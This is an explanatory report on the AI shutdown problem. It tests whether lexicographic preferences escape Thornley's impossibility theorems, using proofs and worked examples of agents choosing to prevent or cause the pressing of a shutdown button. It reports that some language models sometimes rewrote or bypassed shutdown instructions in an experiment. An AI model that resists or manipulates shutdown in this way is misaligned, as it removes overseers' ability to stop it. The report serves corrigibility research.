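# Do lexicographic preferences escape the shutdown impossibility theorems?

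## What is the shutdown problem, and what are lexicographic preferences?

The shutdown problem is how to design an artificial agent that does useful work and still lets people switch it off. Soares and colleagues posed it in 2015, and a small literature of proposals and impossibility proofs has followed. Lexicographic preferences come from the mathematical theory of choice. An agent with these preferences ranks one concern strictly above another and considers the lower one only when its options tie exactly on the higher one. Some researchers have proposed them as a solution to the shutdown problem because they think an agent that ranks obedience strictly above its task will never trade obedience for success at the task.

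### The three requirements

Thornley, in *The Shutdown Problem*, asks for an agent that will

1. shut down when someone presses its shutdown button,
2. not try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button, and
3. otherwise pursue goals competently.

The agent must not try to prevent the button from being pressed or cause it to be pressed. The familiar worry is an agent that disables the button, but an agent that prefers to be off and provokes people into pressing it also takes the decision out of their hands. The agent must be competent too, because a machine that does nothing meets the other requirements. Thornley points out that if the only safe agents are useless, developers may build agents that are useful but unsafe. Soares and colleagues wanted a broader property, corrigibility, which also requires the agent to repair a broken button and let people modify its architecture, but the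 narrower shutdown problem is already hard.

Many goals give an agent a reason to stay on once it understands its situation and can act on the wider world. As the AI researcher Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're ...". MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, doesn't pose this problem because it has no information about being turned off and no way to prevent it.

Language models have already shown behaviour of this kind. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which a model had several tasks to complete and received a warning that starting the next one would trigger a shutdown. Some models let the shutdown happen, but others, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes rewrote or bypassed the shutdown instruction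 and carried on working. The experiment does not show whether those models had anything as orderly as a preference ranking.

Thornley proves three theorems showing that agents whose preferences meet modest conditions will often try to manipulate the shutdown button, even when doing so hinders their goals. To be sure that an agent will behave well, we must be sure that it violates at least one of these conditions. Designers of safe agents therefore need to look for unusual kinds of preferences, and lexicographic preferences are one candidate.

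### Preferences over lotteries

Decision theorists describe an agent by its preferences. These preferences are over lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes, because an agent seldom knows for certain what an action will lead to. In Thornley's framework, each outcome is a trajectory, which is a full sequence of the environment's states and the agent's actions, including its past actions. The probabilities are the agent's own beliefs, which may be wrong. Saying that a machine "prefers" or "believes" something is shorthand for saying that it acts as though it does.

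An agent weakly prefers X to Y when it ranks X at least as high as Y. It strictly prefers X to Y when it weakly prefers X to Y but not Y to X, and it is indifferent between them when it weakly prefers each to the other.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern built the standard theory of choice under risk on four axioms, which Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, set out in modern notation. In plain words:

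- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent weakly prefers one to the other.
- Transitivity: if the agent weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it weakly prefers X to Z.
- Independence: mixing the same third lottery into both X and Y, in the same proportion, leaves the agent's preference between them as it was.
- Continuity: if X is better than Y and Y better than Z, some mix of X and Z with a small enough chance of Z is still better than Y.

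An agent can violate completeness without being confused. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of someone who has no view on whether it is better that two more people learn to read or that two more people live to sixty. If that person were indifferent, a slight improvement to either option, such as a third person learning to read, would make them prefer that option. If they still have no preference after the improvement, they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, a lack of preference that is not indifference. Completeness rules out such gaps.

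An agent that satisfies all four axioms ranks lotteries by the expected value of a single number, its utility. We can measure the utility of an outcome by the risk the agent will take to get something better. In the encyclopedia's example, a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We assign Cardiff the value 1 and Amsterdam the value 0, then offer the traveller a choice between a certain trip to Bangkok and a gamble between the other two. If the traveller is indifferent when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, then Bangkok has the value 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4.

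All of this depends on there being some chance at which the gamble and Bangkok tie, which continuity guarantees. Shakerinava and colleagues state the axiom as the existence of such a tie. Given the other three axioms, this is equivalent to the wording above, because if a mix of X and Z ties with Y, then a mix with slightly less Z is better than Y. Without continuity, the traveller might refuse every gamble that included any chance of Amsterdam. In that case, no fraction between 0 and 1 would put Bangkok in the right place.

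### Comparing options tier by tier

In a lexical order, the short name for a lexicographic preference, each option gets a list of expected values in place of a single one. The agent compares the first entries. If they differ, the option with the higher entry wins and the rest of the list is irrelevant. If they are exactly equal, the agent moves to the second entries, and so on down. With two entries the rule is

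(a₁, a₂) beats (b₁, b₂) exactly when a₁ > b₁, or a₁ = b₁ and a₂ > b₂.

The ranked concerns are called tiers, and tier 1 has strict priority over tier 2. Chipman (1960), in *The Foundations of Utility*, compared this ordering to that of words in a dictionary, where "azure" comes before "bad" even though "z" comes after "a". When outcomes are uncertain, the agent takes the expected value within each tier before comparing options. For example, if tier 1 is the expected number of times the agent breaks some rule, even a small difference in the probability of a breach makes a difference in tier 1.

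A made-up example shows how this affects continuity. Suppose tier 1 deducts one point for each violation of a rule, and tier 2 is the value of the agent's task.

| Option | Violations | Task value | List of values |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 10 | (0, 10) |
| Y | 0 | 5 | (0, 5) |
| Z | 1 | 10 | (−1, 10) |

X beats Y on the task, and Y beats Z because Z contains a violation. A lottery that gives Z with probability p and X otherwise has the values (−p, 10), against (0, 5) for Y. If p is above zero, even one in a trillion, the lottery loses to Y in tier 1, and its higher task value doesn't count. If p is zero, the lottery is the same as X and beats Y. The lottery therefore goes from better than Y to worse than Y without ever being tied with it, which violates continuity.

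For comparison, an agent with a single utility function that subtracts 1,000 points for a violation would score the mix at 10 − 1,000p. This is more than 5 when p is below 0.005, so the agent is very cautious but will still take a small enough risk.

Lexicographic preferences still satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence. They are complete because, of any two lists of numbers, either one ranks higher or every entry is equal. The agent can therefore compare any two options, and is indifferent only when they tie in every tier. The preferences are transitive because the ranking, like alphabetical order, cannot run in a circle. They satisfy independence because mixing the same third lottery into two options scales the difference between them by the same factor in every tier, so the same option is still higher in the first tier where they differ.

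The two classical results on such orders appeared in the same 1954 book, *Decision Processes*. In his review of the book, Suppes (1955) highlights a chapter by Gerard Debreu on when a numerical function can represent a preference ordering, and one by Melvin Hausner on what happens to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory without the "Archimedean postulate", an older name for continuity.

Debreu showed that no function that gives each option a single real number can reproduce a lexicographic order on the plane. The usual proof starts by supposing that such a function exists. For every value of a, it would have to give the pair (a, 10) a higher number than the pair (a, 5), and the two numbers mark off an interval on the number line. Intervals for different values of a cannot overlap, and each contains a fraction, so every value of a would need its own fraction. This is impossible because there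 are uncountably many values of a but only countably many fractions.

Debreu's obstacle arises only with a continuum of options. With a finite list, any complete and transitive ranking has a numerical representation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, so one could give X, Y and Z the numbers 3, 2 and 1. These numbers record only the order, so averaging them over probabilities is meaningless. Once the agent has to rank lotteries, the chance of a violation varies continuously and the obstacle returns.

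According to Hausner's result, as Shakerinava and colleagues state it, an agent's preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence if and only if a lexical order with finitely many tiers can represent them. The order compares expected values tier by tier. A single tier is enough exactly when the preferences also satisfy continuity. A designer who gives up continuity but keeps the other three axioms can therefore use only lexical orders.

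The values in the tiers are not unique. One can add any multiple of tier 1 to tier 2 without changing any choice, because tier 2 matters only when options are tied on tier 1. But adding even a small multiple of tier 2 to tier 1 can reverse choices.

### A running example

In what Thornley calls a shutdown-influencing state, the agent can choose one of three actions. It can Leave the shutdown button alone, Prevent (try to stop people from pressing it), or Cause (try to get people to press it). Choosing Prevent or Cause counts as button manipulation even if the attempt fails. The action changes only the probability of a press, not what the agent can expect after a press or after no press. In this simple setting, manipulation uses no time or resources.

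Thornley specifies only the order of the probabilities, not their values. This example assumes that people press the button with probability 0.1 after Prevent, 0.5 after Leave and 0.9 after Cause, and that the task is worth 10 if the agent keeps running and 0 if it shuts down.

| Action | Probability of a press | Expected task value |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | 0.1 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| Leave | 0.5 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 |
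| Cause | 0.9 | 0.1 × 10 = 1 |

An agent that cares only about the task chooses Prevent, which gains it 4 more than Leave. If the task is worth 10,000, the gain is 4,000. The incentive to manipulate grows with the stakes, so a designer who tries to offset it by a fixed amount has to guess in advance how large the stakes will get.

A lexical order seems to spare the designer that guess. If one good has absolute priority over another, no amount of the second can make up for a loss of the first, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences* explain. The second good still decides between options that are equal on the first. Shakerinava and colleagues illustrate this with a four-step planning problem in which leaving certain states carries a 0.1 probability of an unsafe event. From one starting point, the best plan gives up a high reward on the right and goes left, where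 the risk is lower. From another, both directions are equally risky, so the best plan goes right and collects the reward. They suggest that the same structure could keep an AI system inside a sandbox by ranking its ordinary objectives below staying there.

Benavoli and colleagues propose giving the shutdown instruction lexical priority over whatever task the agent is helping with. With shutdown in tier 1, any difference in that tier would outweigh the 4 points that Prevent gains over Leave, and would also outweigh the 4,000 points.

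## Do Thornley's first two theorems rely on continuity?

Neither theorem assumes continuity, and neither proof uses it, so an agent that violates continuity but meets the theorems' conditions is still subject to both. Benavoli and colleagues argue, however, that solving the shutdown problem requires abandoning the Archimedean property, and they list lexicographic utilities among three necessary requirements for safe AI. A lexical order can escape the First Theorem if one of its tiers counts attempts to manipulate the button as good or bad in themselves, but an agent with a single utility function can escape in the same way.

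### The First Theorem and its conditions

The First Theorem connects an agent's preferences about being on or off with its behaviour in a shutdown-influencing state. In this state, the agent can choose Prevent, Leave or Cause, and it assigns probabilities f, g and h respectively to people pressing the button, where f < g < h. The agent shuts down immediately if they press it and keeps running if they don't.

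Thornley calls what the agent expects if the button is pressed its predicted pressed lottery, P, and what it expects if the button is not pressed its predicted unpressed lottery, U. Trajectories include past actions, so each of the three actions has its own P and U. For example, P_Prevent and P_Leave differ only in whether the agent chose Prevent or Leave.

The theorem has six conditions:

- Option Set Independence: the agent's preference between two lotteries does not depend on which other lotteries are available.
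- Backward Induction: the agent predicts what it would choose or get at the next step, for each action it could take now and each state that could follow. It uses these predictions to work out which lottery each action gives.
- Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation: the agent is indifferent between trajectories that differ only in the actions it chose in shutdown-influencing states.
- Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries: if the agent is indifferent between X and Y, moving probability from one to the other makes no difference to it. It is then indifferent between 0.1X + 0.4Y + 0.5Z and 0.3X + 0.2Y + 0.5Z.
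- Transitivity, as defined earlier.
- Better Chances: for any probabilities p > q, the agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers pX + (1 − p)Y to qX + (1 − q)Y.

An agent that satisfies all six will reliably choose Prevent wherever it prefers some U to the corresponding P, and Cause wherever it prefers some P to the corresponding U.

None of the conditions involves a utility function. Thornley points out that his theorems cover a wider class of agents than the earlier results of Soares and colleagues, which concern agents we can represent as maximising expected utility. Completeness is not among the six conditions either, so the First Theorem also covers agents with preferential gaps, as long as they have a preference between U and P.

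### How the proof works

Suppose the agent prefers U_Prevent to P_Prevent. The proof shows in four steps that it will choose Prevent.

1. The agent is indifferent between the three pressed lotteries. Each trajectory in P_Prevent has a counterpart in P_Leave that has the same probability and differs only in the agent's past action. By Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, the agent is indifferent between each trajectory and its counterpart. By Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries, it is therefore indifferent between the whole lotteries. The same reasoning applies to P_Cause and to the three unpressed lotteries.

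2. The agent prefers every U to its corresponding P. It is indifferent between U_Leave and U_Prevent, prefers U_Prevent to P_Prevent, and is indifferent between P_Prevent and P_Leave. By Transitivity, it prefers U_Leave to P_Leave. The same argument works for Cause.

3. The agent prefers a lower probability of a press. Since it prefers U_Leave to P_Leave and f is smaller than g, Better Chances implies that it prefers fP_Leave + (1 − f)U_Leave to gP_Leave + (1 − g)U_Leave. The first of these lotteries has the probabilities that go with Prevent but a history in which the agent chose Leave. By step 1, the agent doesn't care about that history, so it is indifferent between this lottery and fP_Prevent + (1 − f)U_Prevent. By Transitivity, it prefers fP_Prevent + (1 − f)U_Prevent to gP_Leave + (1 − g)U_Leave. The comparison with Cause goes the same way.

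4. The agent chooses Prevent. By Backward Induction, it takes the lotteries in step 3 to be what its actions give. Thornley assumes that an agent never chooses an action when it strictly prefers another available one, which leaves only Prevent.

If the agent prefers P to U instead, the same steps lead to Cause, because Cause gives the highest probability of a press. Option Set Independence lets us refer to "the agent's preference between U and P" without listing the agent's other options.

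### Does a lexical order meet the conditions?

Thornley does not test lexical orders against his conditions, so the check that follows is original.

**Option Set Independence** holds because the agent compares two lotteries only by their lists of expected values, and adding a third option changes neither list.

A designer could break this condition deliberately by making the values depend on which options are available. Thornley's example is a proposal by Stuart Armstrong, in which the utility function contains a correcting term that varies to keep the agent indifferent to the button. Suppose such a term always makes shutting down exactly as good as the best available way of staying on. If the only way of staying on is worth 1 point, the agent is indifferent between that and shutting down. If another way of staying on becomes available and is worth 2 points, shutting down is now worth 2 points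 as well, so the agent prefers it to staying on for 1 point. Putting such a term into a tier of a lexical order would break the condition, but because of the term rather than the lexical order, since the term would also break it in an agent with only one tier.

**Backward Induction** concerns how the agent plans, and a lexical agent can plan ahead. Shakerinava and colleagues prove this for agents that also satisfy memorylessness, an axiom requiring that past events not change the agent's preferences about what comes next. The value of a sequence of events is then the reward for the first event plus a rescaled value for the rest. The rewards and values are lists, and the rescaling preserves the lexical ranking of the possible continuations unless the first event is terminal. The agent can therefore find the best continuation first and work back from it. According to Thornley, an agent that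 violated Backward Induction would not think even one step ahead, and it is hard to see how it could be useful.

**Transitivity** holds for every lexical order, for the reason given earlier.

**Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries** holds because a lexical agent is indifferent between two lotteries only when their lists are identical. Suppose X and Y both have the list v, and Z has the list z. Then 0.1X + 0.4Y + 0.5Z and 0.3X + 0.2Y + 0.5Z both have the list 0.5v + 0.5z, because the total probability of X and Y is 0.5 in each.

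**Better Chances** might look like the condition most at risk, because it is about small changes in probability, and these are what make lexical orders violate continuity. But it holds too. In every tier, the difference between the two mixes is

[pX + (1 − p)Y] − [qX + (1 − q)Y] = (p − q)(X − Y).

Since p − q is positive, multiplying the differences between X and Y by it cannot change their signs or make a nonzero difference zero. The mixes therefore first differ in the same tier as X and Y, and the difference there has the same sign.

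We can check this on the example that showed how a lexical order breaks continuity. There, the agent preferred Y, with the list (0, 5), to Z, with the list (−1, 10). Compare a 0.9 chance of Y with a 0.5 chance of Y, with Z making up the rest in each case:

| Lottery | List of values |
|---|---|
| 0.9Y + 0.1Z | (−0.1, 5.5) |
| 0.5Y + 0.5Z | (−0.5, 7.5) |
| Difference | (0.4, −2) |

The difference between Y and Z is (1, −5), and 0.4 times this is (0.4, −2). The agent prefers the higher chance of Y, as Better Chances requires. It would still prefer the higher chance if the two chances differed by one in a trillion.

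Better Chances also follows directly from the independence axiom. The lotteries pX + (1 − p)Y and qX + (1 − q)Y both give X with probability at least q and Y with probability at least 1 − p. They differ only in the remaining probability, p − q, which goes to X in the first and to Y in the second. By independence, the agent can ignore what the lotteries share, so its preference between them must match its preference between X and Y. Indifference-shifting follows in a similar way. Every lexical order satisfies independence, so it meets both conditions whatever its tiers contain.

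### Why continuity makes no difference here

Continuity is about a good lottery, a bad lottery and one in between. In a shutdown-influencing state, an agent that doesn't care about manipulation as such faces only mixes of U and P, so there is no third lottery in between for continuity to apply to.

We can go further. If the agent's probability of a press is r, its action has the list of values

P + (1 − r)(U − P).

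A lexical agent prefers actions with a lower r if U is better than P in the first tier where they differ, and actions with a higher r if P is better. So if it prefers U to P, it ranks the three actions by the probability of staying on, and chooses exactly as an ordinary expected utility maximiser that prefers to stay on would.

Some agents that violate continuity avoid the First Theorem, but they also violate Better Chances. Consider an agent that judges each lottery by its worst possible outcome. In the running example, every action might lead to shutdown, so each has a worst outcome of 0. The agent is therefore indifferent between Prevent, Leave and Cause, even though it prefers running to shutting down.

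This agent has no reason to manipulate the button, but it is also indifferent between a plan that succeeds 99 per cent of the time and one that succeeds 1 per cent of the time if their worst outcomes are the same. This indifference shows why Thornley regards Better Chances as a precondition for minimally sensible action under uncertainty. The agent would choose Prevent if Prevent could reduce the probability of a press to zero, because its worst outcome would then be 10.

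The same example shows that the theorem needs Thornley's strict version of Better Chances. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, restates Thornley's conditions in more standard terms. He calls Option Set Independence "menu-independence", describes indifference-shifting as a weakened independence axiom, and replaces Better Chances with "monotonicity", which requires only that a higher chance of the better lottery be at least as good. An agent that looks only at worst outcomes satisfies monotonicity, since it never ranks the higher chance lower, but it has no preference for Prevent. Lexical orders satisfy both versions.

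Decision theorists need continuity mainly to represent preferences with a single number. Blume et al., in *Lexicographic choice under uncertainty*, mention an argument that theorists have assumed continuity, unlike completeness and transitivity, perhaps more for mathematical convenience than because it describes behaviour. Someone who accepts that argument can drop continuity and still derive Thornley's first two theorems, since his proofs never construct a utility function.

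### The condition that a lexical order can break

Unlike the other five conditions, Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation is one that a lexical order may or may not satisfy, depending on what the tiers measure.

Suppose the tiers record how many facts the agent discovers, how long it runs and how much electricity it uses. Two trajectories that differ only in whether the agent chose Prevent or Leave have the same values in every tier, so the agent is indifferent between them and the First Theorem applies. This is true no matter how many tiers there are or how they are ranked. A tier may also assign a high or low value to trajectories in which someone presses the button, and the agent will still satisfy the condition if that tier ignores how the agent tried to influence the press.

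Suppose that one tier counts the agent's own attempts to manipulate the button. Trajectories with Prevent and Leave then differ in that tier even if they are otherwise identical. Step 1 of the proof fails because the agent is no longer indifferent between U_Prevent and U_Leave, and the formula for mixes of a single U and a single P fails for the same reason. The agent may still manipulate the button, depending on where the tier ranks and what the other tiers contain, but the First Theorem no longer shows that it will.

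An agent without strict priorities can also violate the condition, for example if it has a single utility function that subtracts 1,000 points for each attempt. Such an agent satisfies continuity, so breaking continuity is neither sufficient nor necessary for escaping the First Theorem.

Thorstad's objection to the theorem also targets this condition. He notes that other writers have challenged backward induction, independence, transitivity and menu-independence, but he does not dispute them himself. He argues that the theorem describes what an agent prefers when nobody has asked it to shut down. He compares the agent to his dog, which would rather eat something it has found in the street than leave it, but drops it when asked. He therefore adds an earlier step in which a human may request a shutdown. An agent that cares about human preferences will not be indifferent between a trajectory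 in which it resists after a request and an otherwise identical one in which it cooperates.

He also considers an agent that remains indifferent to manipulation as such, but takes the request as evidence that something will go badly wrong if it keeps running. Such an agent may come to prefer P to U. This is compatible with the First Theorem, which then implies that the agent will choose Cause. Thorstad does not count this as a failure, because he drops the requirement that an agent not try to bring about its own shutdown. Under Thornley's requirements, choosing Cause is still button manipulation.

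Thornley agrees that Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation is a natural condition to target, but he doubts that developers could become confident that training had produced a general and strong enough aversion to manipulation. Thorstad replies that developers need to train this aversion only if the agent would otherwise be inclined to cause catastrophes and resist requests to stop, and that Thornley has not shown that it would be. They disagree about what agents will care about after training, and both their arguments apply to agents with a single utility function. Giving the aversion strict priority is relevant to Thornley's worry about strength, but it would not make the aversion more general.

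### The Second Theorem

The First Theorem applies only when the agent has a preference between U and P. An agent that was always indifferent between them would have no reason to change the probability of a press, but it would also have no reason to choose Leave. The Second Theorem limits how often a useful agent can be indifferent between U and P.

Its conditions are Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness. Suppose that an agent satisfies all three and lacks a preference between two lotteries, X and Y. Then

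- any lottery that it prefers to X, it also prefers to Y;
- any lottery that it ranks below X, it also ranks below Y;
- any lottery that it prefers to Y, it also prefers to X;
- any lottery that it ranks below Y, it also ranks below X.

The proof is short. Completeness rules out preferential gaps, so if the agent lacks a preference between X and Y, it is indifferent between them. Let X+ be a lottery that it prefers to X. Since it weakly prefers X+ to X and X to Y, Transitivity implies that it weakly prefers X+ to Y. It cannot also weakly prefer Y to X+. If it did, then since it weakly prefers X to Y, it would weakly prefer X to X+, which contradicts the assumption that it prefers X+ to X. So it strictly prefers X+ to Y. The other three claims follow in the same way.

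Lexical orders satisfy all three conditions, and we can see the result directly from their lists. If X and Y tie, they have the same list, so any list that beats one beats the other. Even a slightly higher value in the lowest tier breaks the tie.

If X beats Y in tier 1, an agent with lexical preferences still strictly prefers X however much Y improves in tier 2. Like a preferential gap, this strict preference is insensitive to some improvements, but it doesn't help with shutdown. In a shutdown-influencing state, an agent with a fixed strict preference between U and P has a fixed reason to manipulate the button.

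### Thirty-six pairs of trajectories

Thornley illustrates the Second Theorem with an agent whose job is to discover facts. In a short trajectory, the agent shuts down early, and in a long one, it shuts down later. In each kind it can discover anything from 0 to 5 facts. To be useful, it must generally prefer more facts to fewer when the trajectories are equally long. Suppose that it always does:

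- short trajectories: 5 facts is better than 4, 4 is better than 3, and so on down to 0;
- long trajectories: 5 facts is better than 4, 4 is better than 3, and so on down to 0.

There are 6 × 6 = 36 ways to pair a short trajectory with a long one. If the agent is indifferent between the short trajectory with 3 facts and the long one with 3 facts, it must prefer the long one with 4 facts to the short one with 3. In general, the agent can be indifferent between each short trajectory and at most one long one. It is therefore indifferent in at most 6 pairs and has a preference in at least 30.

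An agent that counts only facts reaches this maximum because it is indifferent exactly when the two numbers of facts are equal. Adding length as another tier, above or below facts, removes all six ties. The counts below for lexical orders are original.

| What the agent ranks | Prefers the long trajectory | Prefers the short trajectory | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts only | 15 | 15 | 6 |
| Longer first, then facts | 36 | 0 | 0 |
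| Shorter first, then facts | 0 | 36 | 0 |
| Facts first, then longer | 21 | 15 | 0 |
| Facts first, then shorter | 15 | 21 | 0 |

If length comes first, it determines the preference in every pair, since one trajectory is always longer. If facts come first, they determine the preference in the 30 pairs where the numbers of facts differ, and length determines it in the other 6. All four lexical orders therefore yield a preference in all 36 pairs.

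These numbers do not measure how often an agent would manipulate its button. That depends on which pairs it faces, and some of the 36 cannot arise in a shutdown-influencing state. The two trajectories there have the same past apart from what happens to the button, and the short one ends immediately after the press. If the agent cannot lose facts it has discovered, the long trajectory must contain at least as many facts as the short one. This leaves 21 pairs. The long trajectory has more facts in 15 of them and the same number in the other 6.

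In these 21 cases, an agent that counts only facts chooses Prevent 15 times and is indifferent 6 times. In those 6 cases, it chooses Prevent if "longer" is added as a tie-breaker and Cause if "shorter" is added. Either tie-breaker therefore gives the agent a reason to manipulate the button where it had none before.

Thornley calls the example "unduly precise". A useful agent need not rank every pair of equally long trajectories in this way. He concludes only that an agent with many preferences between trajectories of the same length will also have many preferences between trajectories of different lengths. That is enough for the shutdown problem, because each preference between trajectories of different lengths can give the agent a reason to choose Prevent or Cause.

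### Adding tiers never adds ties

The pattern in the table holds for every lexical order, and the proof, which is also original, takes only a few lines.

Suppose an order has tiers u₁ to uₙ. The agent is indifferent between X and Y exactly when

u₁(X) = u₁(Y), u₂(X) = u₂(Y), …, uₙ(X) = uₙ(Y).

Adding another tier, w, anywhere in the order cannot create new ties. If X and Y tie in the new order, they must be equal in w and in all of the old tiers, so they already tied in the old order.

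The new tier preserves all the old ties only if w never distinguishes between lotteries that are equal in the other tiers. This happens when w repeats a measure the agent already uses, for example if w is twice the number of facts. If w measures anything new, it will usually break some ties. If w is placed above an old tier, it can also reverse existing preferences, as when "shorter first" takes priority over the number of facts.

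Suppose an agent has discovered 3 facts and knows that there are no more to find. If it cares only about how many facts it discovers, then Prevent, Leave and Cause all have an expected value of 3, and it has no reason to touch the button. Now suppose we add a second tier that gives 1 for a long trajectory and 0 for a short one. With the probabilities of the running example, the expected values become (3, 0.9) for Prevent, (3, 0.5) for Leave and (3, 0.1) for Cause. The three options still tie on facts, so the agent chooses Prevent because of the second tier, even though that is its lowest-ranked concern.

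Adding tiers also makes ties harder to find when the agent faces uncertainty. An agent with one tier is indifferent between U and P if their expected values are equal, but an agent with five tiers is indifferent only if their expected values are equal on all five.

A designer can create ties by making a tier coarser, for example by rounding the number of facts to the nearest ten. The agent would then not care whether it discovered 11 facts or 14. Thornley's objection to undiscriminating agents, that they become less useful the more differences they ignore, applies here. But a designer cannot make an agent neutral about its button by giving it more priorities. An extra tier can keep an agent from manipulating the button only by giving it a reason to prefer Leave. In a shutdown-influencing state, a fixed tier can do that only by taking account of the agent's own attempts.

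## How much will a lexical agent pay to manipulate its button?

How much a lexical agent will give up to manipulate its button depends on what tier 1 measures. If tier 1 is the button's status, the agent will give up any amount of task value to influence the button, whereas an agent with a single finite scale will give up only a finite amount. Thornley's Third Theorem covers manipulation that requires the agent to give something up. Like the first two theorems, it does not assume continuity, and a lexical order with the button's status in tier 1 can meet all its conditions.

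### Two reasons to leave the button alone

In a shutdown-influencing state, manipulating the button uses no resources, but in practice it takes time, energy and computing power that the agent could have used for its task. Thornley says that this gives the agent "resource-preserving reasons" to leave the button alone. An agent that dislikes manipulating the button in itself has what he calls terminal reasons. He doubts that either kind of reason will keep a powerful agent from manipulating its button. His Third Theorem addresses resource-preserving reasons, and suggests that agents patient enough to be useful will often have stronger reasons to manipulate the button.

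### Trajectories as vectors of utilities

The theorem assumes that a real number, called a utility, measures how far the agent achieves its goals at each timestep. For the fact-discovering agent, this could be the number of facts it discovers at that timestep.

It also assumes **Pareto Indifference**, meaning that the agent is indifferent between two trajectories if they have the same utility at every timestep and people press the button at the same timestep in both. Nothing else about a trajectory affects its place in the agent's ranking, so we can represent each trajectory by a vector of utilities. If people press the button, the vector ends at that timestep with the word "shutdown". In ⟨6, 2, shutdown⟩, the agent discovers 6 facts at timestep 1, discovers 2 facts at timestep 2, and shuts down at timestep 3. The angle brackets list timesteps, whereas the round brackets used for lexical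 orders list tiers.

A perfectly patient agent doesn't care when it gets its utility, so it is indifferent between ⟨1, 0, 3, 4, shutdown⟩ and ⟨0, 3, 4, 1, shutdown⟩. The theorem needs much less than this. Consider three trajectories that differ only at one earlier and one later timestep (the names are not Thornley's):

- Save: ⟨**a**, i − e, **b**, j + ke, **c**⟩
- Keep: ⟨**a**, i, **b**, j, **c**⟩
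- Spend: ⟨**a**, i + e, **b**, j − le, **c**⟩

The bold letters stand for sequences of utilities, possibly empty, that are the same in Keep, Save and Spend. Compared with Keep, Save has e less at the earlier timestep and ke more at the later one, while Spend has e more at the earlier timestep and le less at the later one.

**Patience** holds for a given set of values if the agent prefers Save to Keep and Keep to Spend. For example, with i = j = 10, e = 4 and k = l = 2, the agent prefers ⟨6, 18⟩ to ⟨10, 10⟩ and ⟨10, 10⟩ to ⟨14, 2⟩. Minimal Patience requires Patience to hold for at least one set of values. An agent without Minimal Patience would always maximise utility at the next timestep. Since every action starts a new timestep, Thornley expects that such an agent would seem to us to flail wildly.

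### The proof

Let Stop be the trajectory ⟨**a**, i, **b**, shutdown⟩. It is the same as Keep until the later timestep, when people press the button and the agent shuts down. By Completeness, there are three cases.

1. The agent prefers Keep to Stop. By Patience it prefers Save to Keep, so by Transitivity it prefers Save to Stop. It would accept e less at the earlier timestep if the button then stayed unpressed at the later one.
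2. The agent prefers Stop to Keep. By Patience it prefers Keep to Spend, so it prefers Stop to Spend. It would accept e less at the earlier timestep if people then pressed the button at the later one.
3. The agent is indifferent between Keep and Stop. It then prefers Save to Stop and also prefers Stop to Spend, so both conclusions follow.

The Third Theorem states that an agent satisfying Option Set Independence, Pareto Indifference, Completeness and Transitivity will prefer Save to Stop, or Stop to Spend, for every set of values that satisfies Patience. Completeness matters because it rules out a preferential gap between Keep and Stop. The proof does not use Continuity, because it compares whole trajectories rather than probability mixtures of them.

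The theorem also links patience to the size of the sacrifice. Suppose an agent can gain 100 units of utility at the next timestep by giving up some now. A perfectly patient agent will give up anything less than 100. An agent that values each timestep at 0.9 times the one before will give up anything less than 90, and one that halves the value each time will give up anything less than 50. More patient agents are generally more useful, but they will also sacrifice more to manipulate the button.

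### From a preference to a payment

Thornley illustrates the theorem with the same fact-discovering agent. He says that to meet even a low standard of usefulness, the agent should prefer discovering 101 facts at timestep 2 to discovering 50 at timestep 1. Even an agent that halves the value of a fact with each later timestep would meet this standard, because half of 101 is 50.5.

The example needs one further assumption, which is that the agent doesn't mind whether it shuts down at once or after a timestep in which it discovers nothing. Then

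⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ is better than ⟨50, 0, shutdown⟩, which is exactly as good as ⟨50, shutdown⟩.

By Transitivity, the agent prefers ⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ to ⟨50, shutdown⟩. So it is willing to give up 50 facts at timestep 1 to avoid shutdown at timestep 2, and Thornley concludes that it would spend all the resources it could have used to discover those facts.

In his general statement, he writes more carefully that the agent's preferences between trajectories "suggest" a willingness to spend resources on manipulation. The Third Theorem is about these preferences, and it doesn't include Backward Induction or Better Chances, the conditions the First Theorem uses to get from preferences to actions. Whether the agent pays depends on how much its payment changes the probability of a press.

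The following calculation, which is original to this report, shows why this matters. Suppose the agent maximises the expected number of facts it discovers, and the button is pressed at timestep 2 with probability 0.5 after Leave and 0.1 after Prevent, as in the running example. If the agent leaves the button alone, it discovers 50 facts at timestep 1 and has a 0.5 chance of discovering 101 more. If it chooses Prevent, it discovers nothing at timestep 1 and has a 0.9 chance of discovering 101.

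| Action | Facts at timestep 1 | Expected facts at timestep 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 50 | 0.5 × 101 = 50.5 | 100.5 |
| Prevent | 0 | 0.9 × 101 = 90.9 | 90.9 |

The agent chooses Leave, although it prefers ⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ to ⟨50, shutdown⟩. Prevent reduces the probability of a press by 0.4, so it is worth at most 0.4 × 101 = 40.4 facts. The agent would give up 40 facts for it, but not 50. The resource-preserving reason is enough for the agent to choose Leave here, but it would not be if the agent could discover 200 facts at timestep 2, because Prevent would then be worth up to 80 facts.

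### An order with the button's status in tier 1

Thornley does not apply the Third Theorem to lexical orders, so this check is also original. Let tier 1 depend only on how many timesteps pass before a press, and let tier 2 be the total number of facts. Tier 1 may favour a later press or an earlier one, as in the "longer first" and "shorter first" orders from the example of the 36 pairs.

Option Set Independence, Completeness and Transitivity hold for every lexical order of this kind. Pareto Indifference holds because two trajectories with the same utilities and the same button-press time have equal values in both tiers.

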